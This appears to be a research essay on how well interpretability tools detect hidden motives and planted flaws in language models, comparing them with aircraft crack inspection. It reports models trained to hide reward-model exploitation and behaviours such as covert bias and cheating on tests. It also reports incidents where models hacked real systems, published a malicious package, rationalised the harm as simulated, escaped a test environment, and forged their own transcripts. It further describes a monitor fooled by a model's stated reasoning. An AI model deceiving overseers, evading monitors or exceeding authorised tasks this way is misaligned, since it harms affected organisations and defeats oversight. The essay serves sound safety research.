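A harder problem is that nobody has a good equivalent of crack length for flaws in AI models. Engineers can say which cracks are too short to matter, and they can use the detection curve to decide what to assume about longer ones. Researchers could rank planted flaws by how often they affect behaviour, or by how much training was needed to create them, but a flaw that appears once in a million conversations might be the most dangerous. Without a good ranking, an average detection rate over an arbitrary mixture of easy and hard flaws does not mean much.

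Even if researchers solve all this and the detector catches 299 out of 299 planted flaws, the result applies only to flaws like those. Rummel and Rathke describe an inspection that engineers had qualified for cracks in the middle of a curved slot. The cracks then turned up at both ends of the curve, so the engineers had to test and qualify the method again. Parker and colleagues distinguish natural flaws from those that engineers cut into a specimen or create by loading it. Engineers may need to measure separately how the signals from different types of flaw compare.

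For AI the gap could be much larger. If 60% of natural flaws resemble the planted ones, and the detector finds 99% of those but none of the rest, its real detection rate is about 59%. Testing it on another 3,000 planted flaws would not reveal the problem, because a larger sample only reduces the uncertainty about flaws of the planted kind. Researchers have begun to test detectors on models with planted flaws, and the results help rule out bad detectors. If a detector misses flaws planted in fairly obvious ways, there is little reason to trust it with subtler ones.

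Aircraft engineers can narrow this gap by taking old aircraft apart. Lincoln describes how the Air Force dismantled six wings from its KC-135 tankers, which gave it a record of cracks that had formed in ordinary service. AI researchers have no such record, because listing the natural faults in a retired model would require a working version of the tool they are trying to test.

Even an imperfect estimate of the miss rate would be useful, because developers could plan around it. Following the Air Force's example, they would assume that a model has the worst fault their detector could plausibly miss, then restrict what the model can do so that the fault would be survivable. For instance, they might deny it access to the code that trains its successors. The Air Force's inspection schedule would be harder to copy, because a crack usually grows slowly enough to give inspectors a second chance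 to find it, whereas a model with a hidden goal might do serious harm at its first opportunity.

### Dates for finding cracks and for counting misses

Forney traces industrial X-ray inspection to the US Army's Watertown Arsenal in the early 1920s. By the 1940s, engineers were using several methods on aircraft parts. Rummel and colleagues introduced the probability-of-detection curve in 1971, so for about thirty years people relied on inspections without properly measuring what the inspections missed. A military handbook on making these measurements followed in 1999, and the current version is the Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009).

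The date when crack inspection came into routine use depends on whether "routine use" means any inspection that affected decisions or only inspection required to meet a stated detection rate. The second definition is closer to what a detector for AI would need.

| Use | First demonstration | Error measured | Routine use in consequential decisions | Lag from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack inspection of any kind | Early 1920s, X-rays of metal | 1971, first probability-of-detection curve | By the 1940s, aircraft parts | About 20 years |
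| Inspection held to a stated detection rate | Early 1920s, X-rays of metal | 1971 in the laboratory, 1978 in the field | 1974, Air Force damage-tolerance requirements | About 50 years |

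## Interpretability research and what controlled tests have shown

Interpretability researchers have produced impressive demonstrations for more than a decade, but they have only recently begun to test their tools systematically on models with known flaws. The tools sometimes help to find flaws that researchers planted, though simpler methods often do as well or better. In a large test on behaviour that nobody had planted, the tools didn't help.

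### From pictures of neurons to sentences

In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published a method for visualizing what the parts of an image-recognition network respond to. The early layers detected edges, and the deeper ones responded to more complex patterns. Other researchers then manually examined individual neurons in text-processing networks. Barez and colleagues mention neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length, although nobody had trained the networks to do this.

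In 2020, Chris Olah's team at OpenAI turned this kind of work into a research programme called Circuits. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* summarises the team's openly speculative claims that features are the basic units of neural networks, that the connections between features form circuits, and that researchers can study both rigorously. Researchers first applied sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023, and the method is still changing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a new variant from June.

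Someone still has to work out what each feature means, so researchers have also built tools that describe activations in ordinary words, such as the natural language autoencoder and the activation oracle. An activation oracle, described in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them, such as whether the other model is aware of being tested.

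To train an oracle, researchers need questions with known answers. For example, they can instruct a model to bring up quantum mechanics, record its activations later in the conversation, and train the oracle to predict from them what the model will bring up. A natural language autoencoder can be trained without such answers because it is rewarded only for reconstructing the activation accurately.

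### How the Jacobian lens works

The newest readout is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It turns an activation into a short list of words that the model is disposed to produce, now or later. The procedure is roughly:

1. Take the activation at one layer and calculate how a slight change to it would alter the model's final layer, at that token and at every later one.
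2. Repeat this for many tokens in a thousand different texts, and average the results.
3. Apply the average to the activation you want to read.
4. Use the model's own last step to convert the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and list the highest.

In symbols,

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where h is the activation, h_final is the activation at the final layer, and J is a table of average effects. W is the table the model itself uses to score possible next tokens. The other two operations only rescale the numbers.

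The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text. Suppose a small change to an activation slightly raises the score for "rabbit" in most texts, and raises the score for "hat" a lot, but only in a story about a magician. After averaging over a thousand texts, "rabbit" is still near the top of the list and "hat" has almost disappeared.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens listed "halfway" and "done" as it did so, although neither word appeared in the request or the reply. To test whether the model uses what the lens finds, they replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it was processing a Spanish passage. The model then identified the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it continued the passage in Spanish.

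The study's title comes from a theory in neuroscience, in which a small part of the brain's information is available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the brain processes the rest automatically. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) note that the representations the lens reads account for less than 10% of the variation in any layer. Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the study's findings on an openly available model.

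The lens could be useful for safety. It listed "secretly" and "trick" when applied to a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. But it detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output from the first third of the layers is mostly noise. It could also miss a fault in the model's automatic processing, which is most of what the model does.

### How a readout can invent an explanation

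Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own activation oracles and asked one to explain a model's response to a question about bypassing electronic locks. The oracle's answer was a made-up story about brand names that are easy to remember. Rewording a question could also raise or lower the oracles' scores by about 10%.

An oracle is itself a capable language model, so it can guess a plausible answer from the question alone. It can also reconstruct the words near the activation and paraphrase them, which looks like insight into the studied model's reasoning but only restates the text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to this. The oracles it tested often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and when the researchers asked for specifics, the oracles confidently made some up.

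One way to check whether an oracle is only paraphrasing the text is to give it activations from the same words in two different contexts. If it is only recovering the words, its answers should be the same. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports a marked improvement on this test with a new training recipe. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found a harder problem, which is that an oracle built from a faulty model struggles to detect the same fault in other models. A developer that suspects a fault in its latest model may not have a version without the fault to build the oracle from.

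Natural language autoencoders also produce false claims, even though they are not asked questions that could prompt a guess. Given a text about Korean historical records, one wrongly described it as referring to a particular royal chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They could check these claims against the text, but no similar check exists for descriptions of the model's own state, such as a suspicion that it is being tested.

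The researchers therefore tested such claims indirectly, by rewriting eleven sets of test questions to look more like ordinary requests. In all eleven, signs of suspicion in the descriptions became less common or stayed at the same level, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance. This is decent evidence that the descriptions track something real, but they don't reliably measure how much of it there is. In the blackmail simulation, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model's own written reasoning did, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

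### The auditing game

In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked four teams to find it. The training began with invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the automated graders that developers use to train language models. The study listed 52 biases that these graders supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide this. To win, a team had to discover that the motive behind the model's odd habits was to do whatever it expected a grader to reward.

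*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams uncovered the model's hidden motive. This shows that people can find a motive that a model has learned to hide, but it gives little evidence of how much interpretability contributed. The successful teams could search the training data as well as look inside the model, while the fourth could do neither. The test also used only one model, so it cannot show how often audits miss hidden motives in general.

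Researchers later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the game many times. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the Oxford study, but failed with one trained on data without those documents. The first autoencoder may therefore have been little more than a way to search the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game without giving the agents any training data. Anthropic reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents that had only other tools. The descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, although the autoencoder's training data never mentioned it.

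This was a real improvement, but the researchers already knew where to look. They read activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found features connected with the motive. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not the motive behind them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

At a 12% success rate, a developer who ran 20 independent audits would have a 92% chance of finding the motive in at least one. But on average about 18 of the 20 reports would be wrong, and the developer would need some other way to identify the right ones.

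### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a comparison of probes on a more practical task, detecting harmful user requests. An ordinary probe trained on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. The team also trained probes that could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. A probe using one feature could not fit the training examples, while one using about twenty fitted them well but did distinctly worse on new kinds of request.

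After this and other disappointing results, the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. The comparison favours probes in one respect, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders might still help find faults nobody has thought of, but developers have little reason to prefer the more complicated tool for known dangers.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

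Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a benchmark with 56 test models, by planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They made four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. In each pair, one model then had fairly mild training against confessing and the other had stronger training.

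An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table gives the success rates for some of the tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Reads or changes activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
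| A second AI that wrote many passages for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A second AI that had the model write the user's side of conversations | No | 53.2% |
| A second AI that wrote the first words of the model's replies | No | 51.6% |
| A tool that pushed the model's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all behavioural. Tools that read or change activations were most useful on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. The tool that pushed models towards honesty did particularly badly because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

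Tools that used activations sometimes did better than their averages suggest. On one version of the model that was sceptical about AI regulation, the agent found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. But it found it in 15 of 16 with each of two behavioural tools. None of the tools that used activations helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers.

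The poor results were partly due to the agent. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a stronger one might get more out of the same tools.

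Still, the best tool missed the behaviour in 42% of runs, even with ten guesses per run. To meet the aircraft engineers' usual standard, a detector would have to catch 29 flaws out of 29. The 56 models are also less independent than they look, because they all come from one original model and have only 14 behaviours among them. And because every model had a hidden behaviour, the benchmark cannot show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a sound model.

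### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted flaws might be unusually easy to read from activations, because researchers create them by training a model briefly on one narrow subject. So it makes sense to test interpretability tools on behaviour that arose by itself, as Karvonen, Ong and colleagues did in *Would this change your answer?* (2026).

In one example, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, the model said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the researchers changed only the names of the two inputs, to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The original names suggest a range, and the model seems to have relied on them instead of following the arithmetic.

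An automated system found thousands of behaviours like this and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. For Gemma, the researchers turned the results into 1,294 claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was no more than 15 points.

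Another AI, Claude Opus 4.8, read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some versions of the test, it could also query an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. If these tools reveal why a model does something, they should have improved the estimates.

None of the tools clearly improved accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy with the AUC, which here is the chance that a true claim gets a higher probability than a false one. Across the settings they tried, the tools changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Replacing Claude with models from OpenAI and Google made no real difference. The researchers also had another AI try to improve the prompts and settings overnight, without success.

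The tools usually detected both what the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but rarely connected the two. For the true claims, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues convincingly explain why the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games. A planted secret often appears in the activations as something unrelated to the conversation, such as a study of reward models in a conversation about omelettes, so an auditor can look for what is out of place. In the randomNum case, the words "max" and "min" were already in the prompt, so finding them in the activations does not show whether they caused the mistake.

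The test has limits. The AI could read activations but not change them, since changing them would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Some edits may have had effects that no method could have predicted. Nobody needs a tool for these questions anyway, because anyone can edit the prompt and see what happens. Developers most want interpretability where no such experiment is available, for example to learn whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested changed its behaviour. The tools might be better at that, but it would be odd to trust them more on questions where nobody can check their answers.

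Karvonen and colleagues are also sceptical of the claim, often made by supporters of these tools, that their main value is in suggesting explanations for people to test by other means. They took four cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some behaviour, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In every case, each model named the same cause within its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, so they may have unintentionally hinted at them.

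### Explanations for networks that have learned nothing

A tool can also produce an explanation when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example using BERT, an older language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some patterns in the activations correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

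The random network had learned nothing about film reviews, but its activations still depended on the words it received, so the probe itself could learn that words like "dreadful" go with bad reviews. Other researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to random networks and found features that look meaningful.

This problem is fairly easy to guard against. Researchers can run the same analysis on random versions of the network and see whether the trained one gives a stronger result. If its result is stronger than those from all 20 random versions, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Some of these comparisons take very little computing, even for large models.

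A harder problem arises when several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. If a room has two bright lamps on separate switches, turning off either one leaves the room light, so someone who tests one switch at a time might conclude that neither lamp matters. Large networks often have similar backup routes. Collecting more results from the same experiment doesn't help. The researcher has to try a different one, such as turning off both lamps, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which combinations to try.

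This has happened even with tiny networks on a purely mathematical task. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single one of those 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group. Researchers trained networks to compute the result of combining two rearrangements, then tried to work out how the networks did it.

In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiply the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained on the same task and described a different method, in which the networks sort the rearrangements into families, such as all those that move the top card to third place, and work out which families the answer belongs to. Both groups supported their accounts with experiments.

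In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues found structure that both groups had missed and offered a third account, which partly unified the other two. They also tested it more strictly, by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. For 45% of the networks they trained, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. They could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. So it took three attempts to get a reasonably complete account of a network with one hidden layer.

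How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A probe that reliably catches sabotage is useful even if its designers are wrong about why it works. But an explanation that fits the evidence is not enough to assure a developer that a model has no mechanism for sabotage, because another explanation that includes such a mechanism might fit equally well.

### Is full understanding still a realistic goal?

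In their survey, Barez and colleagues examine whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They see uses for interpretability in monitoring and controlling models, but say it is not clear that current mechanistic approaches are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly. The scored tests support their cautious view of interpretability, which they treat as one methodology among many. The risks they discuss include false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding.

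*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* is more optimistic. It defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks, arguing that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to figure out what is really going on. It points to steady progress in finding circuits that are simpler and describe the network more faithfully, including in networks trained to have few connections. A simpler network would leave fewer competing explanations to rule out. But developers do not build their leading models with so few connections, and it is uncertain how much of the progress will carry over to them.

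Models may also learn to evade a detector, especially if developers use its readings in training.

### Dates for demonstrations and scored tests

Interpretability has clearly reached the first milestone, a demonstration, which dates from 1986 or 2014 depending on what counts as one. It has also reached the second, a measured error rate, for flaws planted in test models. AuditBench is a better choice for the first measured error rate than the 2025 auditing game, which had only one test model. When interpretability comes into routine use depends on what developers do with the results.

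The lag between the first two milestones is much shorter for the newer tools, mainly because researchers can now try a new tool on existing test models. Earlier researchers had nothing to score their tools against. No method in the table has a measured miss rate for natural faults.

| Method | First demonstration | Error measured on planted flaws | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability as a whole | 2014, pictures of image-recognition networks (or 1986) | 2026, AuditBench (or 2025, one test model) | 12 years (or about 40) |
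| Sparse autoencoders on language models | 2023 | 2026, AuditBench (or 2025, one test model) | 3 years (or 2) |
| Activation oracles | December 2025 | December 2025, auditing tasks in the same paper | None |
| Natural language autoencoders | May 2026 | May 2026, one test model | None |

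## How AI laboratories use interpretability in safety decisions

AI companies now regularly use interpretability when they assess a new model, and sometimes when they investigate what a model has done. Decisions that would have been different without it are much harder to find. The clearest exception is the use of simple probes to block dangerous requests, but this falls far short of detecting a model's hidden motives.

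### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the suspicion of a test

When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model behaved very well in safety tests but often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic needed to know how much of the good behaviour depended on this suspicion, which the model might not always state.

Anthropic's researchers used steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model works. Roughly, they compared activations from texts that looked like tests with activations from texts that looked like ordinary use, and subtracted the difference:

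h′ = h − c (m_test − m_real)

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the altered one, m_test and m_real are the average activations for the two kinds of text, and c sets the strength of the change. If the difference between the averages represents "this is a test", the altered model should treat the test more like real work.

Anthropic reported the result in the model's system card, the document on testing that a developer publishes with a new model. With the suspicion suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some tests but still generally behaved better than earlier Claude models. The suspicion therefore probably explains some, but not all, of its good results. The size of its contribution is uncertain because steering can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to suspicion. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points out that simple steering worked better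 here than more complex methods.

The finding did not reverse Anthropic's decision to release the model. The check could still have been useful, because Anthropic would have had a strong reason to wait if the altered model had started blackmailing people. To judge how much the check mattered, an outsider would need to know what result would have stopped the release.

### What later assessments added

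Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in 2026. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the tools revealed the model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested and helped to diagnose several kinds of worrying behaviour.

The findings from the newest models mostly show why developers might need interpretability, not that they have relied on it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions two results that can be obtained without reading a model's activations: Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

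Safety tests clearly changed a release in at least one recent case. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Behavioural tests can detect both problems, so the case is not evidence that interpretability was decisive.

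### Anthropic's October goal

In February 2026 Anthropic set a public goal for its assessments of new models, with a target date of October 1. The assessments were to use interpretability in a way that gave "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", and Anthropic would test the assessment process itself, probably on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of such targets, the company had high confidence of achieving the other parts of the goal but only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts.

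One reason for doubt was Anthropic's warning that interpretability work on a new model might not be finished before the model's first release. Later results couldn't inform the release decision, but they might still lead the company to restrict or withdraw the model.

Anthropic retired the goal on October 19. It wrote that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It had also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended. A separate part of the goal was a systematic check of training data against the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The company stopped running this check routinely because it had found nothing that existing reviews missed.

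This is progress towards routine use, but it does not show that the interpretability part of the goal was met, because the evidence from activations in a system card may only confirm what testers already knew. Anthropic could test whether this evidence adds anything by giving some auditors interpretability tools and others only behavioural ones, then comparing how many faults each group finds. Its earlier auditing game made one such comparison, with encouraging results, but only on a single model with a planted motive.

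Anthropic removed two other goals from its roadmap on the same day, and its archive lists both as "Completed" but this one as "Retired". Anthropic said it was still thinking about which goals would be most effective for alignment.

### Did Claude Mythos 5 believe its own excuse?

The fullest public account of interpretability being used in an investigation concerns four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to hack into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

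In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Throughout, the model's written reasoning described the internet as a simulation.

In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. But if the model's statements were excuses, fixing the test environment would not be enough. The investigators therefore wanted to know whether those statements matched the model's internal state, which is the kind of question interpretability is meant to answer.

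In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes using a natural language autoencoder and the template lens, which scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. The lens detected representations of words such as "probably" and "perhaps", which the model had not written, at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

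The model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool would give the same signal by mistake.

The investigators also interrupted the transcript at various points to ask the model about its situation. In 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) that called its actions harmless, the autoencoder repeatedly produced descriptions of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that these descriptions may simply have summarised the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

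A similar analysis examined a different, unreleased model. When asked what it would do if it knew its target was real, the model said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed. In 210 of those 225 answers it carried on with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. The investigators found a stable sign of rationalisation in ten of the 210, but no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If only the remaining 15 answers were of that kind, the comparison is weak, because at a rate of ten in 210 there would be about a 48% chance of finding no sign in any of them.

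The behavioural evidence was stronger. Investigators showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In its original reasoning, the model clearly judged the systems to be real for only about 1% of its actions. The investigators also replayed the moment before it committed to the PyPI attack, with added signs that the target was real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. It reliably abandoned the original attack only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet.

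Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It called the interpretability results "inconclusive on their own" and most trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, partly because researchers have more experience interpreting these. The interpretability results therefore supported a conclusion Anthropic could probably have reached without them.

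These findings do not seem to have determined what the company did next either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes to the company's practices on August 31, before the findings were published, though staff may have seen some results earlier. The company has since added behavioural tests, including a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by going outside the permitted targets.

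The incident shows why developers would like a monitor that does not rely on a model's own account. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reads transcripts after the event. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it concluded from the talk of a simulation in the model's written reasoning that no harm was occurring. When the investigators hid that reasoning from the monitor, a far simpler fix than reading activations, it flagged about 50%.

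Better interpretability also might not have given an earlier warning. Anthropic's audit before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and the company had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. A tool that reads activations during a test might miss a fault that the test does not trigger.

### Investigations that used only behaviour

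The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The institute's own investigators recreated the test and studied the model's actions, its writing and its answers to questions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar problems in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it believes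 it is in a simulation. If evaluators follow this advice, fewer decisions will depend on working out what a model actually believed.

Interpretability also seems to have played no part in the investigation of a more serious breach. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Investigators from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used.

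Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched OpenAI's 51-page report and then METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of them in either. This does not prove that nobody examined the model's internals, but METR wrote that it could not query the main model involved and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

METR also found that agents had tried to edit their own records, leaving small forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Evidence that does not depend on what the agents wrote seems ideal for such cases, but activations provide it only if someone saves them at the time. Otherwise, investigators have to recreate them by running the model on the transcript, and a forged passage will produce the activations for the forgery. OpenAI's more immediate problem was that its system for monitoring written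 reasoning was not running. The company says the system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach.

### Probes that can stop a conversation

Probes are the least ambitious interpretability tools, but they have the most direct effect on what deployed models do. Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattacks, which include probes, can end a session after flagging a single turn. The classifiers make these small safety decisions automatically and very often.

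Anthropic tested three versions of these probe classifiers on the first three incidents it discovered. Every version stopped each session within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When the investigators ran the classifiers on the models' actions alone, each version flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript.

That is a good result for blocking cyberattacks, but it is weak evidence that the probes can detect misalignment. They detected hacking whether or not it was authorised, flagging many turns from before the models reached the public internet, when the models were still attacking their assigned targets. Anthropic switches these classifiers off for cybersecurity tests because they would flag so much of the activity, so they could not have prevented the incidents.

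Google DeepMind has deployed probes that detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. In January 2026, its team reported in research on cyberattacks that existing probes worked poorly when a dangerous request appeared in a much longer text than those used in training. New probe designs and more varied training examples helped, and the probes worked best when combined with a language model that checked uncertain cases. Probes use activations the model has already computed, so they need little enough extra compute to run on every conversation.

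Researchers can measure how often such a system misses misuse by writing dangerous requests themselves, which is much easier than creating realistic hidden motives. But attackers look for the requests that get through. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its classifiers for biological weapons, and compared it with human testers on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The automated system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 combinations of question and generation, and took only a day or two. An average miss rate on ordinary test requests would therefore be a poor guide to how well the classifiers withstand a determined attacker.

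### Why two teams changed direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should work directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI. They recommend measuring progress with proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and have a clear score. For instance, researchers who want to detect hidden motives in models could start by trying to find one that someone else has planted.

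The team also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if these fail. In its view, researchers can still follow their curiosity but should limit the time they spend on this and use a proxy task to check whether they have learned anything useful.

Disappointing results, such as those for sparse autoencoders, were part of the reason. The team also thought most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that matter most today, which involve large models acting as agents and reasoning at length. Nanda told Rob Wiblin in an interview that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead, because he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking.

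Anthropic announced a similar shift on December 3, 2026. Its interpretability team had mainly pursued a full account of how models work, and Anthropic had hoped that interpretability could reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has turned towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, but it still does some basic research.

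Lindsey's reasons concern demand more than failure. Written reasoning may become less informative, and the recent incidents have increased the need for investigators who can explain why a model acted as it did. The Mythos 5 investigation supports this, since the investigators asked a good question but got only a weak answer with the tools they had.

OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire, an interpretability startup, about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. The talks show commercial interest in the field but are not evidence that OpenAI has used Goodfire's tools to decide whether a model is safe.

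### The case for continuing to seek understanding

Critics worry that the new approach will stop researchers from finding out how models work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability takes more resources than the behavioural methods it is judged against, so the projects that survive will be those that beat a benchmark, even if they explain nothing. The essay describes natural language autoencoders as a failure by either standard, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation, and the explanation can describe thoughts the model never had.

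A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects more broadly that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton, for example, could not have planned his work around the later uses of mechanics. This is true, but it helps little in deciding what to fund, because most research with no foreseeable use does not become as useful as Newton's.

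The complaint about benchmarks is more persuasive. Today's behavioural methods depend heavily on models writing down their reasoning and not recognising tests. If that changes, an interpretability tool that only matches those methods now could become the best one available, and a team that had dropped it for not outperforming them would regret it. To account for this, researchers could also score their tools on tasks where the model's written reasoning is missing or misleading.

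Still, the critics have not shown that full understanding is achievable soon enough to help. Researchers needed three attempts to explain even the small networks that combined rearrangements of five cards reasonably well. For decisions in the next year or two, it makes sense to concentrate on tools that might work by then. But fewer people will then be working on how to be confident that a fault is absent, which probably requires something close to the full understanding that both teams used to aim for.

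### The level of reliance so far

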